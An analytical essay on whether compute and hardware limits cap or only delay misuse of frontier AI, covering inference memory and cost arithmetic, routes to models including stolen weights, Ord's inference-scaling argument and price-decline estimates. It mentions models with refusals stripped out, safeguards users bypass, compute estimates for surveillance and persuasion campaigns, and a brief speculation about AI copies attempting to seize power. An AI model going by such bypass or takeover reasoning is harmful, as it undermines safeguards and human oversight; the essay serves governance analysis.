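# Whether hardware and infrastructure limits cap or only delay the misuse of frontier AI

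## What running a frontier model takes

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. People use them to write software, find flaws in it and answer scientific questions, and the same abilities can help someone break into a network, defraud people or make a weapon. Most of the debate about such misuse concerns what the models can do, but some of it concerns what it takes to run them. Running the largest models takes one or more servers full of specialised chips, with enough power and cooling to support them. Some analysts think this requirement caps the harm a malicious user can do, while others think it only delays it. Still others think it hardly matters, either because harmful uses need little computing or because the obstacle is something other than computing.

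### From weights to text

A trained model is a very large file of numbers called weights. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes them as the billions of parameters that training adjusts and that represent the model's knowledge. Training happens once and is very expensive. Running the finished model to get output is called inference, and it happens every time someone types a question.

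To run a model, an operator first copies its weights into the fast memory attached to AI chips, such as Nvidia's H200. Software then splits the user's text into tokens, units of roughly three quarters of an English word. *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, divides the rest of the process into two stages. In the first, the chips process the whole prompt at once and store some intermediate results for each token in the KV cache. In the second, they produce the answer one token at a time. Each new token depends on the one before it and needs its own pass through the model, so a thousand-token answer takes about a thousand passes. The chips have to fetch weights from memory again on every pass, which explains most of the economics of inference.

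### The memory rule

The memory a model needs is its number of parameters times the bytes each one occupies, plus room for a cache of the text in progress. The textbook works through the example of Llama 2-13B, an older model from Meta with 13 billion parameters. At two bytes each, the parameters take 26 gigabytes. The model also stores two sets of numbers per token in each of its 40 layers, so the cache for one passage of 8,192 tokens takes another 6.7 gigabytes. Four such passages need more memory than the parameters do. Later designs make the cache several times smaller, but it still grows with every token and every simultaneous user.

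The weights of a model with one trillion parameters, at one byte each, take up 1,000 gigabytes. A server with eight H200 chips has 1,128 gigabytes of memory (141 per chip), but vLLM, an open-source program for serving models, uses only 90 per cent of it by default, or about 1,015 gigabytes. That would leave about 15 gigabytes for everything else, including the text being processed. Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI (anyone may download, run and alter its weights), has exactly this size and format. vLLM's set-up guide *Kimi K2 Instruct* gives sixteen H800 chips as the smallest cluster that runs it with texts of about 128,000 tokens, and lists sixteen H200s as a second tested configuration. Both configurations take two servers. A model of 675 billion parameters at one byte each fits on a single server of eight H200s, according to NVIDIA's documentation page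 *mistralai / mistral-large-3-675b-instruct-2512*.

Servers like these also need a site that can supply enough power. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) puts the draw of an eight-chip Nvidia server at 10.2 kilowatts. Two of them would need about 20 kilowatts before cooling, roughly the average consumption of twenty American homes.

Operators can lower the first term of the rule by storing each parameter less precisely. For example, the French developer Mistral released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). At four bits, or half a byte, per parameter, the file is about 610 gigabytes, and Mistral asks for four of Nvidia's newer B200 or B300 chips to run it (Lautier, *Mistral Large 4*). A top MacBook Pro has at most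 128 gigabytes of memory, and a Mac Studio desktop has at most 512. Third parties have compressed the file further, to between 302 and 378 gigabytes at two bits per parameter and 233 at one bit. Those versions would fit on the desktop but not the laptop, and nobody has published a measurement of how much ability the model loses when compressed this far.

Compression also lets the same machines run bigger models. *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, a user's report on Hugging Face, describes running Moonshot's later K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters at four bits, on two servers of eight H200s. The weights took about 103 gigabytes per chip, or about 1,640 in total. Multiplying parameters by bits per parameter gives only 1,400 gigabytes, and this rule underestimates the size of Mistral's file by a similar margin, probably because compressed models keep some parts at higher precision. The rule is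 accurate enough to show whether a model needs a laptop or a server, but not to choose between two servers.

Large 4 activates only 52 billion of its trillion parameters for any one token, and Kimi K2 about 32 billion. In this design, called a mixture of experts, a small routing step picks which parts of the network handle each token. This reduces the arithmetic, but the memory rule still applies to the full trillion parameters because the next token may use different parts.

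### Why a private copy costs more per token

Fetching the weights takes the same time whether the chips then use them for one person's text or for two hundred people's. Operators therefore serve many requests together, which they call batching. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives the arithmetic for the simplest case, a model without experts on a single chip handling short texts:

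$$\text{chip-seconds per token} = \max\left(\frac{pN}{bB},\ \frac{2N}{C}\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $p$ the bytes per parameter, $b$ the number of requests in the batch, $B$ the bytes per second the chip can fetch from memory, and $C$ the operations per second it can perform. The first term is the time spent fetching weights, which shrinks as the batch grows. The second is the time spent calculating, which stays the same for each token. The two are equal at a batch of $pC/2B$ requests. Adding requests reduces the time per token until the batch reaches that size, but not beyond it. For Google's TPU v5e chip, the textbook puts that batch size at 240 requests.

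Mixture-of-experts models need even larger batches. Reiner Pope, who runs the chip start-up MatX, calculated a batch size of two to three thousand requests in his interview with Dwarkesh, *The math behind how LLMs are trained and served*. He said that serving people one by one can cost a thousand times as much per token as serving them together.

A thousandfold saving is near the top of the range. The chips must also fetch a separate cache for each request, and sharing doesn't reduce that work, so long texts make the saving smaller. How To Scale Your Model tabulates theoretical speeds for a version of the 13-billion-parameter Llama with a smaller cache. Eight chips would produce about 240 tokens a second for one request and about 3,760 for 64 requests, roughly sixteen times as many.

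A rough estimate in dollars falls between those two figures. If a chip rents for $2 an hour, the round number that Erdil and Pope both use, sixteen chips cost $32 an hour. Pope's rule of thumb is one pass every 20 milliseconds, which gives a lone user 50 tokens a second, or 180,000 an hour. That works out to about $178 per million tokens. According to Lautier, Mistral charges $2.10 per million output tokens for Large 4. The ratio is about 85 to one, but it is only a rough guide to the gap, because the models differ and a lone request can run faster than Pope's rule of thumb.

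A private copy is expensive mainly because of its idle capacity, not because it is privately owned. *Minions* (2025), a paper on splitting work between personal devices and the cloud, notes that a cloud provider can pool many users' requests, while a private device cannot count on having enough of them at once. Someone who keeps a hundred sessions busy on a private server would recover much of the difference in cost, but the largest operators still have an advantage. LMSYS's *Deploying Kimi K2 with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes running the model on 128 H200s, eight times as many as in the smallest tested set-up. This deployment pools requests from many chips and frees memory on each one for larger batches.

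### Four routes to a model

A would-be user can reach a model in four ways, and they leave very different things for the user to find.

| Route | Who runs the chips | What the user must supply |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's hosted service | The developer | An ordinary computer, an internet connection, an account and payment |
| Another company's hosting of an open-weight model | The hosting company | The same |
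| An open-weight model on the user's own or rented hardware | The user, or a cloud company on the user's behalf | Enough chips and memory for the whole model, plus the skill to set it up; with owned chips, also power, cooling and premises |
| Stolen weights | The thief, or whoever receives the file | Everything the user of an open-weight model needs on own or rented hardware, after a successful theft |

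Users of a hosted service need almost no hardware of their own, but a company controls their access to the model. It can refuse requests, watch for patterns of misuse and close accounts. Anthropic said that it had banned and reported accounts that misused its Claude models, according to CBS News. When a different company hosts an open-weight model, that company has these controls, and the developer may see none of the activity. Microsoft was the first cloud company to offer Mistral's Large 4 in this way. Mistral's licence lets anyone use and modify the weights but requires an agreement from those who resell access as a service.

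On the user's own hardware there is no gatekeeper for the model at all. Justin Cappos, a professor of cybersecurity at New York University, told CBS News that the safeguards in open-weight models are "effectively meaningless", since users can bypass them. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, lists more than 8,000 under the search term "abliterated", the word for a model whose users have stripped out its tendency to refuse. Somebody still controls the chips, however. As Sastry and colleagues point out, anyone who wants to compute must either possess chips or rent them, and whoever possesses a chip can generally shut others out. A renter escapes the electricity bill and the cooling but acquires a landlord. (Whether attackers can get round this with stolen or fraudulently rented machines is a question of evidence, and a later section takes it up.)

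Theft matters mainly for models whose developers don't publish the weights. Sastry and colleagues warned in 2024 that hackers or insiders could take the weights of a model such as GPT-4 and run it out of the developer's sight. Theft gets around the developer's decision not to publish, but the memory rule still applies, and the thief must also work out how to serve a model that came without a set-up guide.

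### Three limits that people confuse

People who say that computing power "limits" misuse may mean any of three things. One is that some actors can't run the model at all. This depends mostly on memory and is close to a yes-or-no question. Sixteen H200s can hold Kimi K2 with long texts, while a laptop can't. The threshold is low by industry standards. Sastry and colleagues estimated that a single copy of a model needs "perhaps only a few dozen chips", compared with the thousands that serve a popular one.

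Hardware also determines how much work the actor can get from the model in a day. One stream at 50 tokens a second yields about 4.3 million tokens a day. Pope told Dwarkesh that a system running full batches would produce around 128,000 tokens a second, or about 11 billion a day, which he estimated was roughly a thousandth of the worldwide traffic of Google's Gemini. Extra chips raise the daily total more readily than they speed up any single task. Erdil shows that chips sharing one model have to exchange results at every layer, and past a certain number of chips, the time spent waiting outweighs the gain from extra computing power. An actor with ten times the hardware can therefore attack more targets at once but may not finish with any one of them much sooner.

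The last is lead time, the time between deciding to add hardware and having it in use. Sastry and colleagues reported in 2024 that even companies with budgets in the billions waited months or years for large orders of chips. This finding is relevant to an actor who wants to run thousands of copies of a model, but much less so to one who wants sixteen chips for a week. Conversely, someone who shows that a model runs on a desktop machine can't conclude that hardware no longer matters without checking how many tokens a day the machine produces.

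Any of the three limits can cap misuse or delay it. A cap keeps a harm out of an actor's reach for as long as the limit stands, while a delay is a limit that the actor outgrows after a time that analysts can estimate. Either term applies only if the limit is the binding constraint, the input whose shortage would stop the actor even if every other shortage were relieved.

A baker has one oven, which bakes 200 loaves a day, but customers ask for 300. The oven is the binding constraint, so more flour or another assistant would not increase output. If a second oven arrives in six weeks, the constraint is a six-week delay. If the building's wiring cannot carry a second oven and the landlord will not replace it, the constraint is a cap, at least until the landlord agrees or the bakery moves. If customers want only 150 loaves, the oven does not limit sales.

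## The case that compute caps the scale of misuse

Copying a model's weights costs almost nothing, but running them takes chips, which can't be copied. Some analysts conclude that weights are worth little without chips. They argue that someone who steals or downloads a frontier model still has to find hardware for every copy they want to run, and that the amount they find limits the harm they can do.

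Sastry and colleagues (2024) point out that any number of people can use a published algorithm or model at the same time, whereas a chip has a finite throughput, and while one actor uses it another can't. A few dozen chips may be enough to run one copy of a model, but deploying it widely takes thousands, and household hardware can't run frontier models efficiently on a large scale. They also expect a model's impact, good or bad, to grow with the breadth of its deployment. If impact depends on deployment and deployment depends on chips, an actor with few chips can do only limited harm, however good the stolen model is. The case for a cap is strongest where harm comes from a large volume of use, because, as they caution, some outputs and some users are far more dangerous than others.

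Even the companies that build these models run short of chips. In *Cut Off*, his 2026 essay on who will get access to frontier AI, Leicht calls serving such models a zero-sum game, because each additional user takes up computing that someone else wanted. He reports that Anthropic was looking for spare capacity in other companies' data centres, including one with its rival xAI. He expects that most people will eventually get access to any given model but that many won't have enough tokens to use it well. Leicht is writing about paying customers, but a criminal with a stolen copy and one server would face the same shortage.

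### Ord's argument from inference scaling

*Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) is the most developed version of this view. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) published the report in October 2025 as a revision of a February essay, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, starts from a change in how developers improve their models. For years they mainly trained bigger ones. Reports then emerged that models substantially larger than GPT-4 had brought only modest gains, while OpenAI's o1 gave better answers when it used more compute on each question, an approach called inference scaling. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Ord compared this approach to giving an employee more time to write a report instead of sending them back to university.

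Research that Ord cites puts a rough exchange rate on the two methods. Ten times as much inference on a task improves performance about as much as three to ten times as much training compute. In February he turned this into a rule of thumb, which counts in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten:

$$\text{effective orders} = \text{orders of training} + 0.7 \times \text{orders of inference}$$

Ten thousand times the inference is four orders of magnitude. It counts as 2.8 orders of training, a factor of about 630.

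A developer pays for training once, and everyone who later holds the weights benefits from that spending, but whoever runs the model pays for inference on every task. Ord told 80,000 Hours that if a developer replaces a tenfold increase in training with inference scaling, each use costs ten times as much. Two generations of models that each replaced a hundredfold increase this way would raise the cost of running a system from $1 an hour to $10,000 an hour. He doesn't expect a price like that to last, because computing costs have long been falling.

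The same chips can therefore run fewer copies of a model that needs more inference. When a developer finishes training a frontier model, it can use the training chips to run copies of it, "millions" of them according to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. If the model instead owes its performance to a hundredfold increase in inference, those chips can run only 1 per cent as many copies and take on 1 per cent as many tasks. Ord notes that this is equivalent to running the same number of copies at a hundredth of the speed, since the total work per day is the same.

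Ord then applies this to theft, supposing that training levels off at about the level of GPT-5 while inference per task grows a hundredfold. A thief would avoid the cost of training but still pay the full cost of running the model. At scale, running costs make up most of the total, so free weights bring "relatively little economic benefit". Open-weight models also lose some of their importance, because users get the weights for free but must, as Ord told 80,000 Hours, "bring your own compute".

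The October report is more cautious than the February essay. In February Ord wrote that inference scaling would lower the importance of open-weight models and of securing the weights of closed ones, but in October he wrote that it would do so "somewhat". He also supposed that training would stall at the level of GPT-5 rather than GPT-4, and he added a passage on misuse, which his February discussion of stolen weights did not cover. In both versions, the point about theft applies only to people who want to run the model at scale.

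The argument also depends on whether the extra inference is used during deployment or during training, a distinction Ord draws. A developer can let a model reason at length, then train a new model to give the same answers without the long reasoning. The gains are then in the weights again, and anyone who steals the weights gets them without having to run the extra inference.

DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero went through many rounds of this process. The finished program had a player rating of 5,185 when it searched through possible moves at every turn, and 3,055, which Ord describes as professional level, when it did no search. Anyone who stole those weights could have run a professional-level player with very little compute, but would have needed much more compute for the search that provided the remaining strength. In October 2025 Ord had not yet seen a company make the full cycle work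 for language models, though he mentions reports that OpenAI may have trained its o3 model on output from o1. He expects developers to use both kinds of inference, so a thief would probably get some of the gains with the stolen model and need to supply the compute for the rest.

### How many agents a given number of chips can run

The number of chips an actor has limits how many agents (models that work through a task by issuing commands and reading the results) it can run at once. By a rough calculation, each chip supports eight agents running the 13-billion-parameter Llama. At the theoretical speed given in the textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, eight chips serving 64 requests at once produce about 59 tokens a second for each request, which is fast enough for an agent. The calculation assumes that each agent needs one such stream.

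The Llama model is small, but a memory estimate for a larger model, Kimi K2, gives a similar result. Sixteen H200 chips have about 2,030 gigabytes available under vLLM's default setting, and Kimi K2's weights take up 1,000 gigabytes. The older Llama design would need about 105 gigabytes of cache for an agent with 128,000 tokens in progress. If a newer design needs a tenth of that, the remaining memory can hold about 98 agents, or six per chip. This estimate covers only memory, and 98 agents with such long texts might run slowly.

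For comparison, Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in August 2026 Anthropic's busiest internal platform was running about 30,000 agents at once on research and engineering tasks. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* puts the figure at over 30,000.

| Chips | Agents at eight per chip | Share of Anthropic's 30,000 | Agents if each needs a hundred times the inference |
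|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 64 | 0.2% | Fewer than 1 |
| 1,000 | 8,000 | 27% | 80 |
| 100,000 | 800,000 | About 27 times as many | 8,000 |

At eight agents per chip, a fleet as large as Anthropic's would need 3,750 chips. At $2 per chip per hour, renting them would cost $7,500 an hour, or 25 cents per agent.

Real agents can cost much more than that. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an April 2026 demonstration in which nine Claude agents carried out an AI safety research project. They worked for a total of 800 hours and used roughly $18,000 of compute, or $22.50 per agent-hour, which is ninety times the estimate above. Part of the difference is probably because these agents ran experiments, which need compute of their own, and because Claude is presumably much larger than the 13-billion-parameter Llama. At $2 per chip-hour, $22.50 rents about eleven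 chips for an hour, so an actor with 1,000 chips could run about 90 such agents, and one with 100,000 chips about 8,900.

However, a chip may support more agents than streams, because an agent that is waiting for a program to finish leaves the chip free to serve others. Mint reports that Anthropic's monitoring analysed more than a billion agent decisions in August. If they all came from those 30,000 agents, each agent made a decision about every 80 seconds on average.

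The estimate is therefore uncertain by a factor of about a hundred. Even at the top of that range, an actor with eight chips could run far fewer agents than Anthropic's fleet contains. An actor with 100,000 chips could run many times Anthropic's number if each agent needs little compute, but less than a third of Anthropic's number if each needs a lot.

### Misuse that needs large numbers

Surveillance of a whole population is the clearest case of misuse that needs scale. Anthropic lists it among the risks of more capable AI, along with manipulation campaigns tailored to their targets, according to The Decoder. If a government wanted a model to read 10,000 tokens of messages a day (about 7,500 words) from each of 50 million people, the model would have to process 500 billion tokens a day. At the textbook's rate of about 40 million tokens per chip per day, that would take roughly 12,000 chips.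 The true number is probably lower, because chips read text faster than they write it. But if the model had to reason at length about each person and used a hundred times as many tokens, the total would pass a million chips. A state with its own data centres might manage the less intensive version, but a criminal group with a few servers could not manage either.

Personalised persuasion needs less compute. A campaign that writes 2,000 tokens a day to each of a million people produces two billion tokens a day, which about 50 chips can generate. Reaching 100 million people would take about 5,000 chips, as would reaching one million if the model used a hundred times as many tokens to plan each message. Compute can limit persuasion on a national scale, but a well-funded group could probably run a smaller campaign.

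The same limit applies to large fleets of agents. An actor with eight chips might run 64 low-compute agents against 64 targets, but not against 10,000 at once. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Ord for 80,000 Hours, extended the reasoning from human misuse to an AI that tried to seize power. He suggested that if the first superhuman systems owed their ability to inference scaling, the world would not have enough compute to run as many copies as a rebellion would need.

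The cap applies to each actor rather than to all actors combined. Sastry and colleagues note that wide deployment takes a lot of compute in total, but no single owner has to hold it, since many people can download published weights and run them independently. A thousand offenders with eight chips each could together run 64,000 agents that each need little compute. Their separate efforts would not amount to one coordinated campaign, but their victims might suffer comparable losses.

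A large fleet can run from many locations, because inference is easy to spread out, whereas training works best when all the chips share a data centre. Ord therefore expects governments to find it harder to control AI by monitoring the largest sites. The shortage of chips would still limit the fleet's size, but officials would have fewer chances to notice the fleet.

### Misuse that needs one success

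The main objection to the cap appears in Ord's own report. Some actors don't need thousands of copies of a model, but want very good performance on a few tasks. Ord's example is someone seeking the information needed to obtain chemical or biological weapons. Inference scaling helps such a person because a model that falls short in normal use may reach the necessary level if it can use far more compute on the one question that matters. More models therefore become dangerous. Ord repeats the warning for open-weight models.

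For example, with a thousandfold increase in inference, a task that normally takes 100,000 tokens would take 100 million. The same eight chips, at the textbook's rate, would produce that many in about seven and a half hours, for about $120 in rent. By Ord's rule of thumb, the result would match that of a model trained with about 126 times as much compute. If a larger model cost ninety times as much to run, like the agents in the April demonstration, the job would take the eight chips four weeks and cost about $11,000. An actor without enough hardware to run even one heavily scaled agent at normal speed can therefore still complete one such task by waiting.

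This calculation assumes the work divides into 64 parallel streams. Separate attempts at one problem divide easily among them, but a single long chain of reasoning doesn't, because each token depends on those before it.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord raised the related worry that an actor with plenty of compute might take a modest open-weight model and greatly improve its results by spending more compute on inference, which would make the spread of open models more dangerous. He then partly withdrew the point, since anyone with that much compute could have trained their own model. This reply works for an actor who wants to run many copies of a model, but not for one who has a single task. As Ord notes elsewhere in the interview, even a millionfold increase in inference, if used only once, takes less compute than the original training did, and regulators who look at total compute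 would probably not notice it.

Harm can also spread beyond the computer that produced it. Sastry and colleagues give the examples of a model designing a new pathogen, which people could then share the design for widely, and a model designing a sophisticated computer virus that spreads across the internet by itself. In both cases, the later damage needs no more AI chips once the model has produced the design. They therefore expect controls on compute to work less well against small deployments, especially where anyone can obtain the weights.

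### Whether extra inference stops helping

The thousandfold calculation holds only if the model makes good use of the extra tokens. Ord reports that current techniques often reach a plateau, beyond which more compute does not improve the result. In February he doubted that a GPT-4-level model could benefit from most of a hundred-thousandfold increase. One reason, he told 80,000 Hours, is that when developers make a model's chain of reasoning ten times longer, it becomes incoherent unless they do a lot more training to keep it on topic.

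This kind of plateau limits a malicious user because someone with an older open-weight model can rent more hardware but can't make the model reason usefully for longer without doing their own research. This limit lasts until a developer releases weights that already have the longer training. Ord pointed out in both versions that developers were moving quickly, since OpenAI's o3 had used 10,000 times as much compute as the small o1-mini. The gains were not always efficient. He told 80,000 Hours that a preview version of o3 wrote as much text as the Encyclopaedia Britannica on one visual puzzle that his ten-year-old child could solve in a couple of minutes.

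Evidence from 2026 suggests that models can now work productively for much longer before they plateau, at least on software and research tasks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR, which measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. METR put the figure for Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and said this was near the limit of what it could measure with its existing tasks. In the April demonstration, The Next Web reports, the nine agents closed 97 per cent of the performance gap the project targeted, while two human researchers closed 23 per cent in a week. Neither result shows how performance changes with compute, so neither can locate a plateau or rule one out, but agents that stopped making progress after a few hours would be unlikely to have achieved them.

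The plateaus have probably moved further in some fields than in others. Ord notes that extra inference helps most where someone can check the answer objectively, as in mathematics and programming. A model looking for a flaw in a program can often test each attempt immediately and discard the failures. A model advising on a biological weapon usually can't, because testing requires a laboratory. Additional tokens may therefore produce more candidate answers without showing which ones work.

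## The case that hardware limits only delay misuse

Any estimate of how many agents eight chips can run holds only for current models and prices. A year later the same chips may run a smaller model that does the same work, and the same money may rent more chips. Analysts who think hardware limits only delay misuse accept that many actors lack the compute for a dangerous task today, but they expect this shortage to shrink every year and try to estimate how fast.

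### Wider access and a moving frontier

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, set out the model behind this view. It concerns the cost of training. They define compute efficiency as the performance a developer gets from a given spending on training compute:

$$p = f_a\big(f_h(i)\big)$$

Here $i$ is the investment in dollars, $f_h$ converts dollars into computing operations, and $f_a$ converts operations into performance $p$. Better chips raise $f_h$ and better algorithms raise $f_a$.

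When hardware price-performance or algorithmic efficiency improves, reaching a given level of AI performance takes less money, so smaller actors can afford capabilities that already exist. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. They also describe a performance effect, in which a given sum buys more performance than before and the largest spenders can reach new capabilities.

In one of their examples, the cost of training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled pictures, fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, or by a factor of about 3.8 a year. Two trends they cite come close to explaining this fall. The computing power that a dollar buys doubled about every two years, and better algorithms halved the compute needed for this task every nine months. Together, these trends would cut the cost by a factor of about 3.6 a year.

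Pilz and colleagues then consider a large developer, a company with a moderate budget and an individual. The large developer is the first to train a model with some dangerous capability X. As efficiency improves further, the company can train one too, and eventually so can the individual, even if the large developer never shares its model. By the time the company has X, the large developer may have a more dangerous capability, Y. In this scenario, the individual never catches up with the large developer but is only delayed in getting X.

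The leader's head start lets defenders learn what new models can do before most attackers can use them. Defenders can also use the better model for defence, for example by finding flaws in software before attackers with weaker models can exploit them. Leaders have also widened the gap by spending more. Training GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023.

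Smaller actors may benefit less from the access effect than this model assumes. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a breakdown of the 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. A factor of 2,700 came from changes whose benefit depends on the scale of training. Someone who trains only small models would have gained the remaining factor of about 2.6 over those eleven years, or 9 per cent a year. The paper notes that other measures of efficiency give much higher rates.

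Slow progress in small-scale training matters less to an offender who can download a model that someone else trained at full scale. Pilz and colleagues point out that publishing a model's weights removes the training cost for everyone at once and can't be undone. The offender then only has to pay to run the model, and that cost also falls as chips get cheaper and smaller models match larger ones.

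### The length of the delay

Suppose a task needs $S$ times as much compute as an actor can afford, and this shortfall shrinks by a factor of $k$ each year. After $t$ years the shortfall is $S/k^t$. The actor can do the task when that reaches one, which gives the wait in years:

$$t = \frac{\ln S}{\ln k}$$

For an actor who can afford a hundredth of what the task needs, $S$ is 100. The wait is 2.9 years if $k$ is 5, 2.0 years if $k$ is 10, and 1.2 years if $k$ is 50.

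Because the formula uses the logarithm of $S$, even a large obstacle adds only a modest delay. If a government cut an offender's supply of chips to a tenth, the offender would wait one more year at $k = 10$ and 1.4 more years at $k = 5$, no matter how short of compute they already were. Ord's hundredfold rise in inference per task would add two to three years at these rates. The wait is shorter if the offender's budget grows. For example, if the budget doubles every year while the cost of the task falls fivefold, the shortfall shrinks tenfold a year, and the wait for $S = 100$ drops from 2.9 years to 2.0.

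The formula only works for a task whose difficulty stays the same. It also treats $k$ as constant, which the evidence on prices contradicts.

### How fast prices fall

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) collected current and past prices for running models on benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI performance. They found that the price of a given level of performance on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering fell by a factor of five to ten each year. Part of this fall came from competition between sellers and part from cheaper hardware. To isolate the effect of better algorithms, they looked only at open models and adjusted for the fall in hardware prices. They estimated that better algorithms alone cut the price by a factor of about three each year.

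That lower figure applies to an offender with a fixed number of chips, since price cuts by hosting companies don't make those chips any faster. At $k = 3$ and $S = 100$, the wait is 4.2 years. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* puts $k$ at 3.22 times a year, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.54 to 6.75, so the wait could be anywhere from 2.4 to 10.7 years. Someone who has stolen a model also has to get a newer model, or better software for running the old one, to benefit from better algorithms.

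Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, announced a faster rate in September 2026, with the price of reaching a given benchmark score falling by a factor of 13 each year. The study, by Luke Emberson and David Roodman, used five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games. For each score, they took the cheapest model able to reach it at each date and counted both the tokens it used and the price per token, according to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*. In early 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series reached a given score on a test of doctoral-level science for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold fall.

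The cost of a newly reached level of performance falls fastest at first, by about 66 per cent a quarter, and slows to 32 per cent a quarter after two years, according to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*. In annual terms, the factor $k$ by which the cost falls starts at about 75 and drops to less than 5. If $\ln k$ declines linearly over those two years and then stays constant, an actor who can afford only a hundredth of the initial cost waits about 1.4 years, compared with 1.8 if $k$ were a steady 13. An actor who can afford only a ten-thousandth waits about 4.2 years, compared with 3.6. Hardware limits therefore delay actors who can nearly afford a new capability for less time than the average rate suggests, and those who are far from affording it for longer.

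Emberson and Roodman suggest an explanation, which they didn't test, that the first company to reach a new level of performance can charge a premium until competitors catch up. If so, some of the early fall in price comes from shrinking profit margins, which doesn't help someone with a stolen model. They also warn that developers may train models specifically for popular tests, and that most users don't constantly switch to the cheapest option.

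Counting tokens matters because a cheaper token doesn't always mean a cheaper task. If a new model costs half as much per token but uses three times as many tokens, the task costs 50 per cent more. An earlier study by Epoch AI measured only prices per token. Its summary in *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token for equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. The price fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level of performance chosen.

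The main challenge to these rates comes from *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026). Louis Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute combined 21,024 posted prices with a single capability scale, built from thousands of benchmark scores, to estimate how the price per token changed for a model of constant capability. From January 2025 to July 2026 it fell by about 40 per cent a year (95 per cent interval 10 to 59 per cent), which corresponds to a $k$ of only 1.7. All of the decline came in 2025.

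Zhu also withdrew the finding, in the first version of his paper, that the price per completed task had fallen. He had token counts only from the summer of 2026 and had applied them to every earlier month. The revised estimates are so uncertain that each is compatible with either a rise or a fall. He accepts that his per-task data can't test Epoch AI's figure of 13, since they cover only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in that study.

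The two studies also measure different things. Zhu's index tracks prices across the whole market, while an offender needs only the cheapest model that can do the job. Zhu also reports a measure closer to the offender's situation, the lowest price per token among models above the 75th percentile of capability in January 2025. That price fell by a factor of about 2.3 a year, faster than his index but still much slower than Epoch AI's estimate.

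| Estimate | Annual factor $k$ | Wait if $S = 10$ | Wait if $S = 100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, cheapest route to a benchmark score | 13 | 0.9 years | 1.8 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues, price of a given performance | 5 to 10 | 1.0 to 1.4 years | 2.0 to 2.9 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues, better algorithms only | About 3 | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| Zhu, lowest price per token among capable models | 2.3 | 2.7 years | 5.5 years |
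| Zhu, price per token across the market | 1.7 | 4.5 years | 9.0 years |

All of these rates support the claim that hardware only delays misuse, since a positive rate eventually closes any gap. But past rates may not continue, and a nine-year delay leaves far more time to prepare than a two-year one. None of the studies measures the cost of a harmful task. The estimates for a break-in or a biological weapon could differ from those for exam questions, just as the rates for mathematics and games differ.

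New abilities can also be expensive to run even as existing ones get cheaper. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, a reply to Ord, accepts that harder tasks often need more steps. It adds that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, lets models do tasks that they couldn't do before with any amount of inference. So the most demanding misuse may be expensive when it first becomes possible, and the delay would start then.

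### From the data centre to the laptop

The cheapest way to reach a benchmark score may be a hosted model, whose operator still controls access, so a low price doesn't necessarily give an offender a private copy. To escape that control, the offender has to wait until somebody publishes or steals the weights of a comparable model and that model fits on hardware the offender can get. This interval is the frontier lag, the time between a capability's first appearance in the best models and its appearance in open-weight or cheap ones.

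Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, wrote in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that open equivalents of frontier models followed after months or years. She added that a task that once needed a world-class computing cluster could often run on a laptop's gaming chip a couple of years later.

The memory rule gives a similar figure for the hardware part of the lag. Kimi K2's weights take up 1,000 gigabytes, about eight times the 128 gigabytes of memory in a top laptop. If the model size needed for a given performance shrank threefold a year, in line with the estimate for algorithms, a model that performs as well as Kimi K2 would fit on the laptop after about 1.9 years. This is a rough guess, because the estimate comes from prices and a model can become cheaper to run without taking up less memory. Compressing the weights would shorten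 the wait.

The hardware part of the lag follows trends in chips and algorithms, but the release of weights depends on decisions by a few companies. One unexpected release can end years of waiting for everyone who already has a suitable server. But if every developer of a leading model kept its weights private and secure, cheap hardware alone would not give offenders a copy.

### Adaptation buffers

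Toner's essay responds to a nonproliferation proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. Governments would keep dangerous models from malicious actors indefinitely by tracking advanced chips, locking down model weights and requiring safeguards in the models. Toner agrees that AI could make catastrophic attacks much easier and that society isn't ready to prevent them, but she objects to keeping the restrictions in place for more than a couple of years.

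Her argument depends on what a policy tries to control. Some policies concern the frontier, meaning the most capable models of that year. A country that wants to know who can build the largest systems can watch the largest computing clusters, because the best models keep getting more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of running frontier models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year. If an actor has a fixed budget that is a hundredth of what it costs to run today's best model, running next year's could cost 300 to 1,800 times that budget.

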